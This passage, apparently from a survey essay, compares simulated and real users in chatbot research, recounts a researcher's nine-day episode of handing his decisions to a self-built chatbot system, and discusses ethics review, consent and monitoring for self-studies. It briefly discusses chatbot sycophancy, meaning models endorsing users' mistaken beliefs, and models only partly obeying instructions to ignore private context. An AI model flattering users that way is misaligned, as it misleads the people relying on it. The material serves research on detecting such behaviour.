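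How a user reacts to disagreement matters most for research on sycophancy. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang had models write the user's next message and compared it with the real one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

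Luna was reacting mainly to whether the chatbot was correct. When the chatbot's position was correct, Luna disputed 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements. When it was wrong, Luna disputed 49% of challenges and 58% of endorsements. Real users' dispute rates changed much less. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot endorsed part of the reasoning. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails.

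That makes Luna a poor choice for a sycophancy test, which needs a user who will hold on to a mistaken belief. Three other simulators, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, although all three pushed back too often. Language models did all the labeling in this study, and when Huang tried two other judges, the gap between Luna and real users almost disappeared with one of them. The result is a good reason to check a simulator before using it, but it is weaker evidence about Luna itself.

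Other comparisons found simulated users too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service problems. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. The customer-service model solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The people were also playing a part, since the researchers had told them which flight to book or parcel to return, so customers who had really lost money might have been even less polite.

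*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, given a character suited to the task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, and praised the chatbot more. Studies that use simulated users could easily overestimate personalization, because these users give the model more personal information than real users would.

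The differences between simulated and real users are hard to fix with better instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found, some of its features became more humanlike, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Liu and colleagues had better results with a model trained on real users' messages, though it wrote only 90 words per conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, found that mixing simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than using either alone.

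Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that models playing the user substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching which model played the user changed the tested system's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

Simulated users are better at comparing models than at predicting one person's preferences. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the details of each of their participants and had it repeat the experiment in that person's place. The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones. But they picked the favorite of the person they were imitating in only 32% of trials, or 40% when they could read that person's own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When real participants expressed their preferences in two ways, their favorite was the same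 68.8% of the time. Simulated users can therefore help determine which model people like best, but they are of little use for studying personalization, which depends on what a particular user wants.

These comparisons give some support to Nicholls and colleagues' doubts about having a model play the user. They don't show whether a model could have played Lee, because they used ordinary requests, and a person slowly losing touch with reality is a much harder role to play.

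### What recruited users do not provide

Recruiting users lets these studies cover many people, but the records are short. The students chatted for two weeks, and the 800 account holders answered questions in one sitting. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied six months of conversations by about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that people's habits hardly changed. Individual users' messages became 6 to 10% more complex, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

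This suggests that two weeks can give a fair picture of how someone writes to a chatbot. The researchers did not examine how a growing store of memories affects the answers. The finding also counts against generalizing from a researcher's own chats, because people who became heavy users wrote differently from light users even in their early conversations. A light user is therefore unlikely to become like the researcher just by continuing to chat.

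Private context is also missing. Jain and colleagues let students delete anything they did not want to share, and six students removed 14 queries in all. Weinberg's return to his old notes app suggests that students may also have taken some questions elsewhere, but nobody can count those. *Safety Nudges* (2026) came closer to everyday use by having 45 people install a browser extension that recorded their ChatGPT or Claude chats for two weeks. Three quarters of them said they regularly used chatbots for personal or life advice, but the participants knew their chats were being recorded.

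The samples include more than one researcher but are still narrow. One study used American students. The memory donors were 72.5% men and needed at least 100 conversations to take part. The standard for a "real user" is also skewed. Huang drew on WildChat, as did Liu and colleagues, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users are much more like Copilot's heavy users than its light ones.

Unlike a researcher's own archive, these studies allow comparisons between people, but they lack the archive's length and private detail. The table compares the ways of obtaining a user for a study.

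| | Own history | Role-play | Simulated users | Recruited users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Months or years | As long as someone is willing to type; 116 turns for Lee | Often under 25 turns, though software can produce more | One sitting to two weeks; donated records can be longer |
| Realism | Real needs and private detail, from someone who may know the hypothesis | Depends on how well the player understands such users | Often too polite, wordy and open; varies with the model | Real needs, but people know that researchers will read the chats |
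| Control | High with copies sent through an API, low in a live account | High once the transcript exists; the player steers it before that | High, with any number of repeats | High with random assignment or replay, low in people's own accounts |
| Cost | Little money, a lot of time | Days of skilled work | Very low per conversation | From $75 a person for two weeks, plus recruitment |
| Generality | One user | One author's idea of a user | Useful for ranking models, poor for individuals | The group recruited, often students or paid online participants |

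## Harm, consent and privacy

A researcher who recruits users has to protect them and ask permission to use what they write. When the researcher is also the user, both steps are easy to skip because nobody else seems to be involved. The episode that Cheng and Song describe is a warning that such a study can harm the person running it.

### Nine days in February

The main researcher built his system in about three days and finished it on February 4, 2026, after working through the night. It was about 23 kilobytes of text in two files, which he loaded into a commercial chatbot. One file was the psychological self-portrait mentioned earlier. The other defined an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a "meta" mode for examining the system itself, and told the model to use the portrait only in emotional mode.

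That morning he wrote to a friend, "It can think for me, it can reflect for me." The next day he asked an acquaintance, whom the paper calls Giovanni, for "external input that does not come from an AI". Giovanni sent four criticisms. The researcher wrote a new style file, had the model compose a reply, and sent it without mentioning the model. Giovanni noticed a "bot quality" in the reply but could not explain it.

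On February 6, another observer, "Valentino", watched over a shared screen as the researcher stopped answering him and typed Valentino's words into the chatbot instead. Valentino at first thought this was a demonstration, and tried hard to interrupt when he realized it wasn't.

The next morning, after sleeping, the researcher told Giovanni who had written the reply, and that evening asked Valentino for help. He went back to the system on February 8 without knowing why, and used it for the last time on February 10, when he found it boring. Ten days later he invited Valentino to become a co-author.

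Valentino's account is the best evidence in the paper, because he saw the behavior himself and did not know that anyone meant to document it. Giovanni's account is weaker. He was right that a language model had written the message, but people often have chatbots write awkward replies without losing the ability to think for themselves.

Cheng and Song are most confident in a technical claim about how models process instructions. They consider this claim independent of the researcher's state of mind. They rate the evidence for their account of the episode as medium, and describe their ethical argument as conceptual and the case as an illustration of it. They do not claim that other people would deteriorate within 48 hours.

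The grade is medium because the researcher has a bipolar I diagnosis, and a hypomanic episode could have produced some of the same behavior. Cheng and Song give three reasons to doubt this explanation. They say the researcher had gone five years without a recorded recurrence, which makes an episode less likely but does not exclude one. They say the changes stopped as soon as a third party interrupted him, but this is hard to reconcile with his return to the system on February 8. They also report that a redesigned system caused no similar trouble, but that comparison has serious problems.

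They nevertheless conclude by presenting the case as evidence of which technical conditions are "sufficient" to produce such a collapse, a much stronger claim than their grades support.

### The technical claim

When a language model writes a token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token it can read. For token *i*, the weight is

α*ᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*)

Here *sᵢ* is a score for the token's relevance at that moment, and the sum covers all the tokens. The exponential function is always positive, so no weight is ever exactly zero. Cheng and Song conclude that an instruction to ignore the portrait can reduce its influence but cannot guarantee its removal, since that would require keeping the portrait out of the conversation.

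The mathematics is right, but it applies to every token in every conversation. A soup recipe at the start of a chat also has a positive weight when the model later answers a question about taxes. Suppose the portrait and the rest of the conversation have the same number of tokens. If all the scores are equal, the portrait gets half the total weight. If its scores are 2 points lower than the others, it gets 12%, and if 10 points lower, less than 0.005%. A positive weight therefore shows that the portrait could have influenced the answers, but not that it influenced them much.

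Cheng and Song did not measure the influence. They acknowledge that models follow such instructions much more often than chance, and argue only that the instructions become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This is plausible. In the PersistBench follow-up described earlier, a similar instruction reduced GPT-5.2's sycophancy, but most of it remained.

They also predict that a longer, more detailed instruction to ignore the portrait will make the model use the portrait more, because the instruction describes what is in it. A researcher could test this with little effort by giving fresh copies of a model the portrait with no instruction, a short one or a long one, and asking blinded raters how much each answer draws on the portrait.

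Even if the portrait affected every answer, that would not explain why the researcher handed over his decisions. On the morning he finished the system, before he had talked with it much, he wrote that it could "think for me." Cheng and Song take the message as a sign that his goal had probably already shifted from supporting his thinking to replacing it. He may have wanted to hand over decisions and built a tool that let him. If so, perfect separation between the modes would not have stopped him.

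### The redesigned system

The researcher then built System B, where changing modes meant deleting the conversation and opening a new one, so the portrait was absent in analytical and meta modes. Cheng and Song report no similar collapse "under identical user conditions" and attribute this to the separation between modes.

He used the two systems under different conditions. System B's first documented productive use was on February 11, when it helped him draft an email. By then he had slept, asked for help and lost interest in the first system. He also knew what to watch for, and other people were watching him. The new system no longer kept old conversations, and he had removed material that encouraged the model to speculate about his psychology. Any of these changes, or the end of a hypomanic episode, could explain the better outcome.

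The comparison shows that he could use a chatbot for at least one ordinary task soon afterwards without obvious trouble. Deleting conversations is a sensible way to keep a portrait out of a model's context, provided the product's memory feature does not add it again.

A researcher would normally settle the question by alternating the two systems in random order, but nobody should send a person back to a system that may have harmed him to find out whether it did. Testing the models with an invented user, as Nicholls and colleagues did with "Lee", is safer, though it can only show what a model would write to such a person.

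The researcher later gave up System B as well, after concluding that no design can restrain a user who wants to push past its limits. Cheng and Song consider protecting people who do not want to lose control an engineering problem, and stopping people who choose to risk it an ethical one. They admit that the second category shifts responsibility onto the user, and that the person proposing it has a stake in how readers judge his own case.

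### When the effect changes the person recording it

A researcher who studies whether a chatbot is making her less independent has to record the effect using her own judgment, which the chatbot may be changing. Seth Roberts had an easier problem when he tested a diet on himself, because the diet couldn't change how his bathroom scales worked.

Suppose she rates her reliance on the chatbot every Sunday, and the rating stays at 3 out of 10 for three months. Her reliance may have stayed the same. It may also have grown while her idea of normal reliance grew with it:

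change in rating = change in reliance − change in her standard

If both rise by 2 points, her diary shows no change.

Self-awareness may not solve this. On the evening of February 6, the researcher said he had deliberately chosen a rapid and probably irreversible process. He understood much of what was happening and had asked for outside criticism, yet he used that understanding to deflect the criticism better. Cheng and Song call this "metacognitive co-option", in which a person's ability to reflect on his own thinking starts to serve the behavior it should correct. They present the idea as unvalidated, and it rests largely on one exchange with Giovanni, but it is still a good reason not to treat an insightful diary as proof that its author's judgment is sound.

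Cheng and Song apply the same criticism to their own paper. The person who went through the episode also analyzed it, using a theory he had held throughout. They concede that they may have chosen the theory because it vindicates his experience, and that a study whose main analyst is its only subject cannot resolve this doubt.

The researcher's state of mind affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Timestamped messages do not change with it, and outsiders can score the model's answers without relying on her judgment. An outsider can also rate the diary entries in shuffled order with the dates removed. The researcher can rate her first week's entries again in the twelfth week to check whether her standards have changed.

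Outside observers' reports can also be hard to interpret. On February 9 and 10, Valentino noticed phrasing and punctuation typical of chatbots in the researcher's messages. Cheng and Song interpret this as contamination that persisted after the researcher felt he had recovered. But the researcher had used the system again on February 8 and early on February 10, and Cheng and Song have no clean samples of his earlier writing for comparison. Valentino may have noticed the effects of new use, or how the researcher already wrote.

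### Who reviews a study of oneself

Review boards are committees that assess research on people before it begins. Cheng and Song state that their study was exempt from this review under "the self-documentation exemption", but they cite no rule that creates such an exemption.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator conducts research. According to Oregon State University's *What if I want to enroll in my own research study?*, federal rules do not distinguish between self-experimenters and other subjects. The university says it reviews these studies to protect researchers from unwarranted risks and to let a neutral third party question the credibility of the data.

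Hospitals and universities worry particularly about researchers' enthusiasm for their own studies. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005) warns that staff may take unwarranted risks in the excitement of generating new knowledge. Its *111.9 Organization Policy on Investigators as Study Participants* (2025) generally discourages self-experimentation and requires a specific justification and advance approval. The University of Houston requires review even when the investigator is the only subject.

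Institutions disagree about whether autoethnography needs ethics review. Under Teachers College's *Autoethnography*, guidance from a graduate school in New York, investigators who analyze their own records are not research subjects, so they do not need approval. In Canada, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 Interpretations* (2021), which explains the national policy on research with people, treats the researcher as a participant and requires review. York University's *Guidelines for Conducting Autoethnographic Research* (2025) applies this requirement even to someone writing about camping alone in the woods. A researcher keeping a chatbot diary could therefore need approval in Toronto but not in New York.

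Independent researchers may not have an ethics board. The Panel on Research Ethics limits the Canadian policy to research under institutions eligible for federal research money, unless other organizations adopt it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) covers research that a US federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Cheng and Song list themselves as independent researchers, so they may have had no board with authority over them. If so, the effect was the same as an exemption, because nobody outside the project assessed the risk beforehand.

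The four studies in the table had very different oversight.

| Study | Whose words or data | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Song | The main researcher's | None, under the exemption they claim |
| Pan and colleagues | The first author's | Exempt under institutional guidelines, as low-risk research on the author alone |
| Nicholls and colleagues | An invented user's | Exempt, because there were no human participants |
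| Wellyanto and colleagues | The lead author's and his contacts' | Board review, with a separate protocol for deceiving the judges |

The exemption for the Lee study makes sense under the American definition, because the research was about models. But the same reasoning could leave a real user unprotected. If a researcher chats about her life for six months and scores only the model's answers, she can argue that she studied the model and not a person. She becomes a subject if she also keeps a diary about her feelings, even though her exposure to the chatbot is the same.

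### Other people in the archive

A researcher who consents to a study of her own messages cannot consent for the people who wrote to her. Most of the messages in Wellyanto's archive came from other people, who had not explicitly consented. Wellyanto and colleagues describe this problem with Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information remains subject to the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. Someone who confides in a friend expects the friend to read the message, and has not agreed to its use in an experiment ten years later.

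Canada's Panel on Research Ethics generally expects a researcher to seek consent from the people involved if she wants to use journals or other material that she did not originally create for research, though a board can alter the requirement in exceptional circumstances. Athabasca University's *Guidelines for Conducting Autoethnographic Research* (2024) counts people as participants if they feature in the researcher's experiences and provide data that the study needs. Under this guidance, it would be difficult to use Wellyanto's archive without asking the people in it, but contacting them all would be a huge task, and some of his friends had died.

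As a further precaution, only Wellyanto read the raw messages, which never left his device. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced names with codes, and deleted the list linking names to codes before the messages went to Google's services, which supplied the model and the search index. This reduced the risk, but a message can identify its writer without a name. The judges were Wellyanto's friends, so a leaked story could have reached the people most likely to recognize whom it concerned. A facilitator watched every chat and could stop it if a story leaked, but none did.

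Conversations with a chatbot contain fewer messages from other people but can still reveal a great deal about them. In the memory trial described earlier, the researcher's 20 quarrels would each involve somebody else. The Panel on Research Ethics entitles people mentioned in a self-study to privacy protections even if they are not participants. Changing names, the usual method, works poorly here because the researcher's own name is on the paper, so readers can easily find out who "my husband" is. A pseudonym also does little to hide an observer who becomes one of a paper's two authors, although Valentino did consent to appear.

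Software is making it easier to bring other people's messages into a study. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The people who correspond with the user get no notice and cannot opt out. European data protection law does not cover purely personal use of one's own correspondence, but Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption does not amount to permission and is unlikely to extend to research. A researcher who connects her messages for convenience and later decides to study her account may find that she has already included hundreds of people in the study.

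### Privacy against replication

The more private a history is, the harder it is for others to check what a researcher concluded from it. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their processed messages, so they describe the prompt template as the part that others can reuse. But the template does not contain the messages that made the system imitate Wellyanto, and nobody can now check whether he removed conversations that made the imitation look worse.

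Destroying data can also conflict with other rules. The Panel on Research Ethics notes that Canada's health research agency requires its grant recipients to keep original data for at least five years after a grant ends. Boards and researchers should therefore agree, before the study begins, on a deletion date that leaves others time to challenge the results.

Nicholls and colleagues avoided the conflict by inventing their user, Lee. They published Lee's whole conversation, the probes, all the answers, the coding guide and the program that collected the responses, so anyone can give Lee's history to a new model. This is a major advantage of role-play, and it helps compensate for doubts about how realistic Lee is.

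A researcher who uses her real history has options between publishing it and withholding it entirely. She can keep the archive private, run probes sent by outsiders on a copy of it, and return only the scores. This lets others test her conclusions with questions she did not choose. Returning the full answers would be more informative but riskier, because an answer might repeat something a friend had told her. She could also replace the real people and events with invented ones and publish the edited history, after checking that it has a similar effect on the models she tested.

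### Monitors, stopping rules and logs

Written rules would have helped the researcher in February, but only if someone else could have enforced them. When Giovanni tried to help, he received a message written by the chatbot, so a monitor should talk to the researcher in person or by phone as well as in writing. The monitor also needs authority to end the study, because Valentino could only try to persuade a friend who did not want to stop.

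A stopping rule is most useful when it depends on something other people can observe. "Stop if I become too dependent" relies on the researcher's own judgment, which the chatbot may be changing. A researcher could instead agree to stop if she misses a night's sleep, hides her use of the chatbot, or lets the chatbot answer the monitor for her. In this case, the sleep rule would have applied on February 4, before the first full day with the finished system. The rules should also specify who decides whether the researcher may start again, since the researcher here twice decided on his own to resume.

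Safety thresholds do not help if nobody is alerted in time. Pan and colleagues had a doctor review some episodes and suggest when to seek help, and their chatbot started conversations about abnormal glucose readings, but only outside sleeping hours. In the third week, Pan's sensor recorded 2.9 millimoles per liter at night, a possible case of low blood sugar, and Pan noticed it only the next morning. The reading may have been false, because such sensors are less accurate at low levels and can misread during sleep. Pan would have been asleep during a real episode, so a second person with an alarm would have been a better safeguard.

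An independent person should also have access to the chat logs, ideally through automatic copies that the researcher cannot edit. This helps readers trust her choice of quotations and lets the monitor notice changes she has not reported, but it also gives one more person access to private messages. To limit that access, the researcher can keep the logs herself and publish a hash of them every evening. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. An auditor who later sees the logs can confirm that she has not altered them since, though the hash will not reveal conversations she held in another account.

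Measures that protect the researcher also affect the results. A monitor who calls every week may keep the researcher from becoming isolated, and a stopping rule ends a study just when a serious effect may be developing. A study with both will tend to underestimate the harm that could come to someone using a chatbot alone. Researchers should accept this limitation and report every call and interruption along with the other data.
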